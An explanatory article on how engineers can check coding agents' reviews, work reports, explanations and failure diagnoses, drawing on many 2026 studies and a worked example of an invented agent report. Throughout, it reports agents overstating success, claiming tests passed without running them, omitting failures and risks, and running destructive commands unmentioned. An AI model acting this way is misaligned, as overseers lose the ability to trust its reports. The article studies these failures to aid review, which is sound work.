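Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported about 50% more problems than those who worked alone, but found no more of the planted faults. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of those faults on average, and the developers added few others. They also kept 89% of ChatGPT's points. Two outside developers rated each problem's severity from one to three. The planted faults averaged 2.2, and the other problems ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. ChatGPT missed some serious faults, including a function that used base 8 instead of base 16 to convert numbers to hexadecimal.

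The AI's review seems to have replaced part of these developers' own search, though it did not make them worse at finding planted faults. Reviewers who worked alone commented on a more varied set of lines, while those with an automated review mostly stayed near the lines it mentioned. The automated review did not make them more confident, so overconfidence is unlikely to explain the narrower search.

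AI reviewers have improved a great deal since then. The best one that Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* caught 71.9% of known bugs in its first five comments. A developer who starts from comments that good would probably find more faults than one who works alone, but it is less clear whether they would find many of the bugs the AI missed.

In sentence D of the invented report, the agent lists 12 input-handling defects and says that no others remain. A conscientious reviewer might spend a day confirming all 12 and feel, with some justification, that they had checked the audit. But they would have looked only where the agent had already found something, and a thirteenth defect would be somewhere else.

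O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people engage with a task before they saw the AI's answer reduced overreliance but took more effort. Tufano and colleagues similarly suggest that companies could withhold the automated review until reviewers have submitted their own.

### Too much to review

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Kerner (2026), in the VentureBeat article *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*, reports that half of the respondents had seen pull requests per developer rise by at least 25% since adopting AI tools. Two thirds said pull requests had become larger, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

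Most respondents (82%) said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But when asked how well they understood that code, 58% said they grasped the intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the architecture and how much it could break. This last figure may be the most relevant for assessing sentences C and E of the invented report, because a reviewer without that context cannot recognise a wrong claim about the architecture, however carefully they read it.

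CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe that human reviewers cannot keep up. The results are also opinions about review rather than measurements of it.

Practitioners give similar explanations in public. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) sampled 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and used language models to label what people said about code review. A common explanation is that agents produce code faster than people can review it, so reviewers skim, then tire and lose the motivation to review well. Another is that neat, conventional-looking code makes reviewers less careful, or as one writer put it, "polish can lower the reviewer's guard".

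Agarwal and colleagues present this as a theory for others to test. Keen early adopters and companies with products to sell write a disproportionate share of such posts, and AI may have written some of them. Some reviewers in the collection react the opposite way, treating an agent's code as especially suspect and reading it more closely. The workload explanation is plausible, and people with very different interests offer it, but neither the survey nor the posts can show that a heavier load causes shallower review. An experiment would have to give similar reviewers different amounts of work and compare how many errors they missed.

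### Nobody to explain the intent

When a colleague writes an architecture assessment, a reader can ask what worried them, which parts they looked at and what they chose to ignore. Several practitioners quoted by Agarwal and colleagues complain that agent-written code has no author who can answer such questions. The reviewer has to work out what the change was for before judging whether it succeeds. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this makes review slower, less effective and more draining.

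For *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience, from 31 countries. They use "reviewability debt" to mean the work left to reviewers when generated code arrives without stated reasons, evidence that somebody checked it, or a person responsible for it. Respondents did not reject pull requests just because an AI had written them. They were more willing to review one if a person had limited its scope, explained it and would answer questions.

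This evidence only partly supports the idea that a missing author leads to acceptance. Checking takes more effort when the author is missing, but the respondents said they would often postpone, reject or closely audit such work. Their survey answers may not match what they do in practice. Also, unlike a maintainer who receives a stranger's pull request, someone who asked an agent for an assessment wanted the document and may need it for a meeting that day.

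Reviewers can ask an agent what its report left out, and Greenblatt found that agents usually admitted omissions when he questioned them directly. But reviewers will ask only if they already suspect an omission or make a habit of asking.

A long, well-organised document may also mislead readers because length used to be some evidence of care. A person who wrote 30 pages about a system had probably spent weeks studying it, but an agent can write 30 pages in minutes. This explanation is an inference from how people ordinarily judge each other's work, and none of these studies tested it.

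### Developers object often

There is substantial evidence that reviewers play an active role. The best source is the SWE-chat sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, because they record what developers did. In the first release, from April 2026, developers pushed back against the agent in about 41% of turns, and only 44% of agent-written code survived into their commits. In the current release, developers pushed back in about 46% of turns in Claude Code sessions, or 50% counting interruptions. The share of code that survives has risen to 59%, and developers discarded most of the rest rather than rewriting it.

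The researchers' definition of pushback includes changes of mind, such as asking for a different approach halfway through, so not all of it is error detection. A language model labelled the prompts, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with human experts 79% of the time about whether there was any pushback. The true share of discarded work is probably higher than the survival figure implies, because developers who gave up on a session altogether often left no record in the data. The rise from 44% to 59% could mean that agents improved, that developers became less demanding, or that different people joined the dataset. Still, the numbers show that developers don't accept whatever an agent gives them.

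Teams have also become less willing to merge agents' code without review. Agarwal and colleagues found that over half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 in the public GitHub projects they examined had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written pull requests. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

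Felder and colleagues, however, cite research in which developers who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests came to approve more of them and write fewer comments on specific lines. The two trends are compatible, since a team can review more pull requests while giving each one less attention. The counts also depend on who qualifies as a reviewer. In the data that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, 40% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had asked for the work.

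### Visible failures and plausible prose

Developers may object often and still accept much uncritically if they object to failures they can see but let plausible prose pass. A misplaced button or a program that still crashes is hard to miss, while a false explanation of how retries work may cause no trouble for months. This is an inference, because no study has compared how often developers object to wrong explanations and to wrong code.

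The SWE-chat data fit this explanation reasonably well. Work on user interfaces, where mistakes appear on screen, had one of the two highest rates of pushback of any topic, at 74%. Developers pushed back less when they asked an agent to explain or test code than when they asked it to write or change code. The other topic with a 74% rate was debugging a version-control tool's records, which involves little visual work. However, most of those prompts came from a single project, and a bug that persists after a supposed fix is also easy to notice.

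Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions, including some from SWE-chat, and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of them, and had misunderstood the project or its behaviour in 12%. Developers can easily check whether the agent followed their instructions because they wrote them, but a misreading of the code is harder to detect, especially for someone who asked the agent because they didn't understand the code.

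A simpler explanation for the difference is that agents may be right more often when they explain code than when they change it. Their many incomplete answers on SWE Atlas are some evidence against this, but those questions were hard, and an incomplete answer to an ordinary question may be good enough.

Tang and colleagues also provide some evidence against the inference. In 23% of the episodes, the developer objected to an agent's inaccurate account of its own work, which is an error in prose. Perhaps developers caught many of these errors because the program contradicted the account, as when an agent said it had fixed a bug that was still there. But no one would have a reason to doubt Sentence B until the shop lost an email connection at the wrong moment and a customer complained about a duplicate.

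Chat records cannot show whether developers object to wrong explanations as often as to wrong code. Tang and colleagues counted only failures that a developer objected to in the conversation, and explicitly excluded those the developer missed or corrected without comment. A better test would have experts check against the code the explanations that developers accepted in real sessions. Researchers could then compare how often developers had objected to wrong explanations and to wrong code.

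### Long documents

No study appears to directly measure how often engineers accept errors in a long architecture assessment or audit written by an agent. The closest evidence is about implementation plans, in which an agent describes the changes it intends to make.

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review such plans. Six skimmed them, limited the time they spent or accepted them with little review. One read at most a page before accepting, and later found that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Another said repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Five of the ten had accepted plans that they did not fully understand.

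Several of these practitioners had sensible reasons. They could undo the changes, or they expected to inspect the code that followed. One spent under five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Readers of an assessment often can't rely on a later check like this. If the head of the shop's team accepts sentence C, no code will follow that shows whether it was true. If they accept sentence E, the team may work on a separate payments service for months before anyone can tell whether it was a good idea.

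The interviews also suggest that when practitioners do read, they often check whether the agent understood their request rather than whether its proposal would work. One described a plan that depended on a connection the company's network did not allow. That restriction was recorded only in another team's documentation, so comparing the plan with the request would not have revealed the problem.

The tool reviewers use can change what they focus on. Felder and colleagues had 16 developers review plans in the ordinary planning modes of Claude Code and Codex, and in a tool that lists an agent's assumptions and decisions separately and lets the reader challenge each one. With this tool, a larger share of the developers' comments were about what the software should do and how to verify it, and a smaller share were about how the plan was presented. The developers also took longer to review plans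 with it.

The researchers interviewed ten people they found through their own contacts. The interviews show that experienced practitioners sometimes accept long documents without understanding them, but not how common this is or how many of the accepted documents were wrong. To find out, researchers could give engineers an assessment of a system the engineers maintain, with planted errors about its tests, behaviour, structure and defects, and record which claims the engineers check and which they believe.

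## Checking what the agent says it did

In a random sample of coding agents' work reports, more than a third contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. Agents seem to invent actions fairly rarely. More often they did something real, such as running tests or uploading a fix, and then claimed more than the result showed. A reviewer therefore has to find the evidence in the execution record and check that it covers the same thing, conditions and version as the claim. Reports also leave out failures and risks, so it also helps to ask the agent about those directly.

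### How often reports are wrong

Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, took one work report from each where they could, and compared 435 reports with the records of the work. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one unfaithful claim, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more.

The standard was reasonably fair to the agents. A missing test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful, and the researchers left a claim unresolved if they could not settle it from the records, so the true share of affected reports may be higher. The share of individual claims that were unfaithful is lower than the share of affected reports. It was roughly a fifth of the claims the researchers could settle, judging by the scores Yang and colleagues published for an automated detector. These results come from SWE-chat data, and company projects may differ.

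Blatant misreporting is less common. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, ran 14 combinations of agent software and model on small coding tasks, 18 times each, and compared the final messages with logs of the agents' commands. Parikh looked for runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of its 18 runs and Claude Code did in two, but most combinations never did. These results are compatible with the 37% figure, because Parikh's scripts checked for a few specific failures and would miss claims that exaggerate something true.

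Agents can overstate their success much more when a task has a step that looks like completion. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) tested agents on AnalysisBench, a set of 35 tasks that involve installing a code analysis tool and running it on a real project. A general-purpose agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed success on every task, but a manual check confirmed only 57% of them. With the weaker GPT-5-nano, the agent again claimed success on every task, and the check confirmed 9%. Some agents stopped once the tool had printed its help page or analysed a toy file.

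The models in this experiment are now well behind the best. Bouzenia and colleagues also averaged the claims over three runs but manually checked only one run. One agent that specialised in setting up projects claimed less success than the check confirmed with two of the four models.

Bouzenia and colleagues' own agent reported its results most accurately. It could stop only after a separate run of the same model, shown only the evidence, accepted that the analysis had run on the right project. With Gemini-3-Flash, the agent claimed success on 97% of tasks, and the manual check confirmed success on 94%. When the researchers removed the evidence check from a version running DeepSeek-V3.2, confirmed success fell from 89% to 69%. This was a single run of 35 tasks, but it suggests that requiring evidence before an agent stops can improve its work as well as the accuracy of its report.

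It is unclear whether agents' reports about their own work are becoming more accurate. In the 20,574 sessions that Tang and colleagues examined, developers' objections per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the problems that remained. That share may have grown because other errors declined faster, so it does not show that agents misreported more often.

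The growth in misreporting's share of problems may also reflect a change in the mix of sessions. Misreporting made up 27% of problems in command-line sessions and 20% in code-editor sessions, and command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months. The share still rose within each type of session, but the increases were not statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that developers met fewer problems overall, but there is no clear evidence that agents' reports improved as quickly as their code.

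### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

To find out what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues collected a different sample, made up of claims that a developer had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 of them into four categories. The shares below cover only errors that somebody noticed, and unnoticed errors may follow a different pattern. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fit more than one category.

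**Overstated success (69.3%).** An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result (uploaded it to a shared repository) and reported "Done". But the pull request it was supposed to update came from a contributor's separate copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, so the pull request had not changed. Neither the passing tests nor the successful push showed that the agent had updated the pull request.

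Other claims in this category described behaviour that the code did not produce under some conditions. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default had no effect.

**Misreported observations (13.3%).** An agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting problems, but kept only the summary line of the output, which listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same summary when it has found problems. Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when an action took place, or what it had changed, so a reviewer who looks only for invented actions would miss most of the errors.

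**Faulty technical explanations (12.4%).** The sound in an application was not working. An assessment the agent had delegated suggested that one component might not be receiving any audio. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that the component "doesn't carry audio data". It had not tested the component separately from the rest of the sound system, so it could not tell which part was at fault.

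**Misattributed evidence (8.3%).** After pushing a fix, an agent reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was for an older commit that was still running. The new build had not started.

These errors take time to sort out. In 286 cases that Yang and colleagues traced, the developer sent an average of 4.29 further messages (median three), and the agent spent an average of 12.71 minutes (median 5.57) responding and running commands. A minority of long cases raised the averages. These times exclude the gap between an agent's reply and the developer's next message, and therefore most of the developer's reading and thinking. But they include some time the agent spent finishing work that somebody would have had to finish anyway.

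### Automating the comparison

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which has a model compare a report with the record of the work that preceded it. The model picks out each claim it can check, looks for the kinds of error described above, and returns a verdict with the relevant evidence. As a baseline, they gave the same model, GPT-6 Astra, the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports.

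| Method | Share of unfaithful claims it flagged (recall) | Share of its alarms that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| Simple request | 59.7% | 78.8% |

FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the baseline 80.42% on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives faithful and unfaithful claims equal weight. In one report, the agent described a list as having "infinite scroll", although the user had to press a button to load more items. FaithDetector flagged the error, but the baseline missed it. FaithDetector could be too strict, however. It rejected a claim that an installation had created a file, because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim, since the file had been absent before and the installation normally creates it.

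A general request to find false claims may miss about four in ten of them. FaithDetector had both a prescribed procedure and a list of likely errors, so the experiment doesn't show why it did better. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share some of the detector's mistakes.

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to match claims in agents' reports with the agents' logs. Of 99 claims that simple text matching had failed to match, the model judged 67% to be supported, while a human coder accepted only 36%. Although these claims were harder than average and the model was much weaker than GPT-6 Astra, a reviewer who delegates the matching should still ask for the exact passage that supports each claim and read it.

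### What reports leave out

A report can be accurate and still leave out something important. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' final messages referred to only about one in 11 of the actions in a session. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical final message made four claims. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because earlier messages may have covered some of the work and readers don't need to know about every file the agent opened.

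It is more useful to know whether a reader can learn the facts that matter. In the CTXGAP study, reported in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent work on 37 real bugs in four stages: investigate, make a fix, run the tests, and assess the remaining risk. After each stage, a model used the full record to write questions about the state of the work, such as what had failed or what risks remained. Another run of the model tried to answer them from different parts of the record.

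| What the reader was given | Average length in characters | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Latest report | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything visible in the terminal | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full record without the agent's private reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| Full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The percentages include partial credit for partly correct answers. Some gap was inevitable, because the questions came from the full record and a report has to leave things out. Some questions were also about details that a supervisor might not need, such as the names of two test scripts. But on a sample of questions that two models had both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions, readers of the reports still scored 55.3%, compared with 91.4% for readers of the full record. At the final stage of the 30 tasks in which the agent had fixed the bug, the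 gap was still 34.8 percentage points.

All the readers were models, so the experiment doesn't measure what an engineer would understand. An engineer might understand more than a model by filling some gaps from knowledge of the project, or less by skimming a long report.

One of the omissions could have affected users. While working on Django, a framework for building websites, the agent found a risk for sites with certain custom user accounts. Someone who changed their password and then visited the site from another device might get a server error instead of being logged out. The agent's reports did not convey this, even though its last instruction was to assess the remaining risk.

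In another task, the agent temporarily removed its changes to test the original code for comparison. The command crashed before any tests ran, and the agent had to restore its changes from backup copies. It reported only the later, successful comparison. The failure did no apparent harm, but a reviewer who knew about it might have checked that the agent had restored everything.

#### Which additions help

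Two annotators examined 195 of the facts that report readers had missed. Both attributed the largest part of the gap to facts that the report mentioned without enough detail (55% for one annotator and 59% for the other). Xu and colleagues then tested adding material to reports of this kind. A bare mention of the event made no detectable difference, while an excerpt of the evidence raised the score by 18.9 points compared with the mention. They had chosen the excerpts with the answers in view, which inflates the result. Without the excerpts that overlapped most with the answers, the gain was 13.8 points.

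Better writing also helped. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the agent's reports at about their original length, readers' scores rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. Telling the model to focus on the kinds of fact readers most often missed produced a score of 75.7%, no detectable improvement over the ordinary rewrite.

In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues kept the original reports and added a summary. They then measured how well readers could recover facts that could not be inferred from the reports alone.

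| Added summary | Typical length in characters | Recovery of these facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.7% |
| Ordinary progress summary | 1,573 | 3.1% |
| Summary with a fixed structure | 3,184 | 28.1% |
| Summary targeted at commonly missed facts, kept short | 1,461 | 11.0% |
| Summary targeted at commonly missed facts, full length | 5,694 | 60.2% |

The targeted summaries focused on failures, facts established during the work, progress and the state of the environment. A reviewer who asks an agent to "summarise what you did" is making roughly the request that helped least. Asking specifically for failures and unfinished work, with evidence for each, and accepting a longer answer should work better. This is an inference from experiments in which models read the summaries, but the request is easy to try.

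### Matching claims to the record

A reviewer first splits the agent's report into claims. Yang and colleagues suggest concentrating on those that affect what a team will accept, merge, release or build on. A false statement that a security fix has reached customers matters a great deal, for example, while a wrong count of to-do items may matter little.

The reviewer next finds the part of the record that bears on each claim. Reading the whole record is rarely practical, since records in the CTXGAP study were about 25 times as long as the reports. The reviewer can instead search for the command that ran the tests or uploaded the changes. The saved record is better for this than the terminal window, which may collapse or cut off long output.

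The reviewer needs to see the command that performed each action the agent claims and the step that verified each outcome it claims. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, the agent reported "All tests pass" but had never run the tests. Its only relevant commands had searched the text of the test files. When there is a real result, the reviewer should read the complete output, as the Biome case shows.

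Evidence that exists may still not support the claim. Three questions catch most of the mismatches described so far.

- **Does it concern the same object?** A user asked an agent to show an error message on a particular card in an application. The agent edited a similar-looking list on the settings page, then reported that the message would appear on the card. The edit was real but in the wrong place.
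- **Did the same conditions apply?** An agent tested whether a plugin would start, using a simple stand-in for the program that the plugin belonged to. It started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it should start normally. The user tried it in the real program and it hung.
- **Is it the same version?** *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, describes a report by GPT-5.6 Sol that its finished program produced the required output. The delivered file differed from every version that the model had run.

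The easiest question to answer is often whether the agent tested the same version of the code that it delivered. Git, which most projects use to store their history, gives every commit a unique identifier, so the reviewer can compare the commit the agent tested with the one it delivered. The reviewer can also check the record for edits made after the last test run, which would mean the test result applies to an earlier version.

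The reviewer should then ask the agent what it skipped, what failed, what it worked around and what it left unverified. In the CTXGAP study, the agent answered 93.6% of questions correctly when asked directly, though a model that had seen the full record wrote those questions. A reviewer who has read only the agent's report wouldn't know to ask about, for example, password changes on a second device, and has to ask broader questions. Greenblatt's experience suggests that these often work too.

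Reviewers can also check where the agent departed from its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent strayed from its stated plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. Their measure compared only broad types of action, such as reading, editing and running commands, so it can't show that the reports were false. But a change of plan is a sensible place to look for something the agent omitted or misdescribed.

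Before the work starts, a reviewer can ask the agent to report any failure. *Truthgate* (2026) describes a small pilot in which a model received tasks whose tests could not all pass. When the instructions included "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", the model reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that sentence, it declared the task "done" in four of 12 runs, though it still disclosed the failure in its written report. The pilot used one small model, which never hid a failure under any of the instructions, so the results are only weak evidence about agents that hide failures.

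The agent's answers are also a report on its work, so the important ones need checking in the same way. After checking, the reviewer classes each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. If a claim is unsupported, the reviewer can run the missing check or remove the claim from the report.

Running the check again is sometimes quicker than searching the record, and it is the only option when no record survives. But a new test run only shows whether the tests pass now. The reviewer needs the record to find out whether the agent had grounds for saying they passed, which matters if the reviewer has to decide how far to trust the agent's other claims.

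### Checking sentence A

The invented report begins, "I ran the full test suite, and all 412 tests pass." The head of the shop's team searches the execution record for the test command and finds one run, early in the session. The last line of its output lists 412 tests passed, none failed and 37 skipped.

The agent did run the tests, and 412 passed, but the test program skipped the other 37 of the suite's 449 tests. A test program can skip a test when something the test needs is missing, and it does not count the skipped test as a failure. All 37 belong to the payments module. They need a password for the payment company's practice system, and the agent did not have one.

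The team lead then compares the version the agent tested with the version it reported on. After the test run, the agent downloaded a colleague's newer commit and based the rest of its report on that version. The new commit may not have broken anything, but the record contains no test result for it.

The lead asks the agent which tests it did not run and which commit it tested. The agent immediately names the 37 payment tests and the older commit, and both answers match the record. It had this information when it wrote the report, but nobody had asked for it.

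| Claim in sentence A | What the record shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran the tests | One complete run of the test command | Supported |
| The run covered the full suite | 37 of 449 tests skipped | Contradicted |
| All the tests pass on the code described in the report | 412 passes on the previous commit, and no run on the current one | Unsupported |

An accurate version would be: "On the previous commit, 412 of 449 tests passed. The 37 payment tests did not run, and I have not tested the current commit." To find out whether the current commit passes, the lead can supply the missing password and run the whole suite on it, which may take only a few minutes.

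Sentences B and E also depend on the payment module, whose tests were skipped. A successful payment triggers the confirmation emails in sentence B, and in sentence E the agent recommends turning payments into a separate service. Until the payment tests run, the 412 passes are weak evidence about that module.

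## Checking explanations of how a system behaves or why it fails

Coding agents usually explain software clearly and name the files and functions involved, but neither is good evidence that an explanation is right. On one recent benchmark, the best agents correctly named the faulty part of a failing system in almost nine cases out of ten. But studies that also examined how agents investigated found that they often gave the right answer without collecting the evidence for it. A reviewer can test an explanation by running the system in a case where a rival explanation predicts a different result, then removing the supposed cause to see whether the effect goes away.

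### Clear answers with missing facts

Yang and colleagues built RepoProbe, a benchmark of questions about how repositories work, from developers' discussions rather than bug reports. Bug reports often contain an error message that names the faulty file, so a model can find the right code without understanding the system. They started with 5,233 answered discussions from popular projects created since 2024. In the last round of filtering, they discarded more than half of the remaining candidates, mostly because a model could answer them without studying the project.

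Each answer could earn ten points. Nine were for technical facts taken from the answer that the original developer had accepted, and one was for clarity and organisation. Twenty models answered the questions in Claude Code. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Points for technical facts | Points for clarity | Answers with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 84.7% | 26.0% |
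| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.2% | 79.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.6% | 85.6% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.2% | 70.9% | 21.2% |

All 20 models scored higher for clarity than for facts. Some of this gap comes from the marking, because answers were meant to lose the clarity point only for severe incoherence or fabrication, while the other nine points required particular facts. The ranking is more informative, since GPT-5.4 scored highest for clarity but three other models scored higher for facts.

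Answers earned full marks least often on questions about what the software does and how data moves through it, at 15.8% on average, compared with about 19% on questions about structure or implementation details. The models tested are no longer the best. A Claude model wrote the checklists and marked the answers, and answers that solved the problem differently from the accepted one may have lost points unfairly.

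Yang and colleagues also had a model mark answers by overall impression, without the checklist. It gave the same answer 50% in one run and 90% in another, because it treated one statement as a contradiction of the reference in the first run and as useful extra detail in the second. With the checklist, it identified in every run that the answer had left out the second of two solutions. The experiment involved only AI markers, but human reviewers could use the same method by listing what a correct explanation must account for before they read the agent's version.

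### Proposing a change before understanding the system

Yang and colleagues use "edit bias" to mean a model's habit of proposing code changes when it should first work out how the existing system behaves. In one example, a developer on Windows got a permission error when a program tried to create a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. The developer asked whether the project could add a setting for where to save the logs.

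GPT-5.2 answered yes and planned the new setting in detail. But the setting would not have fixed the error, because the program would have tried to create the same kind of link in the new folder and failed again. The maintainer solved the problem by copying the file instead of linking to it. The model's mistake is understandable, since it answered the question as the developer phrased it.

Among answers that scored below 60%, edit bias was the main problem in 10.4% for GPT-5.2, 13.0% for a Claude model and 24.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. On average across the three models, misreading code that the model had found (32.7%) and giving vague or incomplete explanations (28.2%) were more common. An AI model sorted the failures, and the researchers checked by hand only those it labelled as edit bias, so the other percentages are less certain.

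References to things that did not exist accounted for only 3.7% of these failures, so a reviewer who checks only that the files and functions in an explanation exist will miss most bad explanations.

### File names are weak evidence

*Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured the specificity of agents' answers separately from their accuracy. Four models answered questions about ten well-known Python projects under three conditions: without access to the project, with the code but no comments or documentation, and with the full project. The agents could search and read files but could not run the software. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 0 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and specificity. Specificity meant how far the answer referred to particular files, functions or patterns in the code.

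The table gives the lowest and highest of the four models' average scores on 100 questions written from the projects' documentation.

| What the agent could see | Accuracy | Completeness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 2.43–3.28 | 2.38–3.13 | 3.54–4.05 |
| Code without documentation | 4.13–4.33 | 3.65–3.98 | 4.82–4.97 |
| Code and documentation | 4.53–4.80 | 4.18–4.68 | 4.78–5.00 |

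When the agents could read the code, nearly all their answers scored near the top of the scale for specificity, so specificity did not distinguish the better answers from the worse ones. Agents that saw no code also gave fairly specific answers, presumably because the models had learned about these popular projects in training, but those answers were much less accurate.

The accuracy scores above 4 suggest that most of what agents wrote after reading the code was right. Agents also name files when they are wrong, which makes their mistakes harder for a reader to spot. Opening the files an agent cites is still worthwhile because a missing file shows that something is wrong, though finding the file shows only that the agent knew about it.

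Removing the documentation lowered the average overall score on these 100 questions from 0.931 to 0.860, where 1 is perfect. All four models scored lower, and completeness fell most. On another 528 questions, which Zhang and colleagues had restricted to facts recoverable from the code, the average hardly changed (0.864 with documentation and 0.857 without). Agents evidently work out much from code alone, but they miss caveats and reasons recorded elsewhere.

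However, an AI model wrote the reference answers to the 100 questions from the documentation alone, so an agent that repeated an out-of-date description could score well while being wrong about what the program does. No human validated the questions or the marking. For the 528 code-based questions, an automatic check found small discrepancies in 61.6% of the reference answers. The benchmark is better evidence of how the conditions compare than of how often agents are right.

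### Finding the faulty component

A diagnosis explains why a system failed. The root cause is the fault that set off the other effects, and it is often far from where users notice the problem. Researchers who cause a failure on purpose already know its root cause, so they can grade diagnoses objectively without an expert-written rubric like the one in SWE Atlas.

In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 90 failures from eight public collections. The failures occurred in systems made up of many cooperating programs, called services, and the agents had to work out from logs and measurements which service or machine was at fault. Codex ranked a true root cause first in 87.0% of cases when running GPT-6.1 Sol and in 68.9% when running the weaker GPT-6 Luna, compared with 5.5% for random guessing.

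Luna was also less consistent. Its three runs in Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76%, and it solved about a third of the cases in some runs but not in others. For Sol, that share was 7% to 8%. If two runs of the same agent name different causes for a failure with a single cause, at least one diagnosis is wrong, so reviewers can sometimes detect an error with little effort by running the agent again. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because both may make the same mistake.

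In one of the failures, a configuration error stopped a shop's inventory service from receiving requests, so it logged no errors. The cart service logged hundreds of refused connections, and some of the older diagnostic methods misidentified the cart service as the cause. Codex compared the timing of the two services' logs and found that inventory had been answering until 01:59:22 and that the refusals began one second later. The decisive sign was that inventory's activity had stopped, which a search for error messages alone would not have found.

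The 87% figure probably overstates how well agents would diagnose ordinary incidents. Bi and colleagues excluded failures with several faults and failures they could find no trace of in the data. They also scored only the name of the faulty component, so an agent could correctly name the inventory service and still be wrong about what happened to it.

### Right answers without the evidence

Two other benchmarks scored the investigation as well as the answer. For *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) caused 754 faults in two demonstration systems, an online shop and a train-ticket service. They recorded what a set of diagnostic tools returned during each fault, so every agent could investigate the same failure. They also listed the facts needed to establish each fault's cause (three on average) and accepted several ways of finding them.

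GPT-5 named both the right component and the right type of fault in 68% of cases on each system, the shop and the ticket service. For between 40% and 50% of these correct diagnoses, it had not collected all the necessary evidence (33.1% of all cases on the shop and 29.4% on the ticket service).

The researchers checked 100 such investigations by three models to see whether their standard was too narrow. In 73, the agent had found an informative error message and stopped without tracing it to its source. In 22, the evidence fitted more than one explanation and the agent had guessed. Only five had established the cause by a valid method that the researchers had not listed.

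One agent blamed a slow product catalogue on an artificial delay in the code. It had seen response times rise from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds but never opened the code. The answer was correct, because the code contained a deliberate three-second pause. The benchmark made this guess easier by giving agents a list of possible fault types, which a developer investigating a real incident wouldn't have.

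In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) studied faults that cause no error message. In their main example, a company's dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because the system is using the previous day's exchange rates. One agent examines the rates and the payments and follows the figures through to the total. Another reads only the revenue figure and a log, then guesses. Both blame the exchange rates, so a benchmark that marked only the answer would give them the same score.

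Seven commercial models found the root cause in 48% of cases on average. On average, 18% of their correct answers were unsupported, meaning the agent had looked at less than half of the chain of evidence. Cloud-OpsBench required complete evidence, which may be one reason its figure is higher. Neither benchmark measures whether the agent understood what it opened. Kwok and colleagues also accepted only one chain of evidence for each fault, so some answers counted as unsupported may have had good evidence behind them.

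The same model can investigate more thoroughly when it runs in a different agent setup. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in a simple loop and in Codex. On the ticket service, the share of cases with complete evidence rose from 38% in the loop to 81% in Codex, while the share of correct diagnoses rose from 55% to 67%. Codex took more steps and used about 60% more text.

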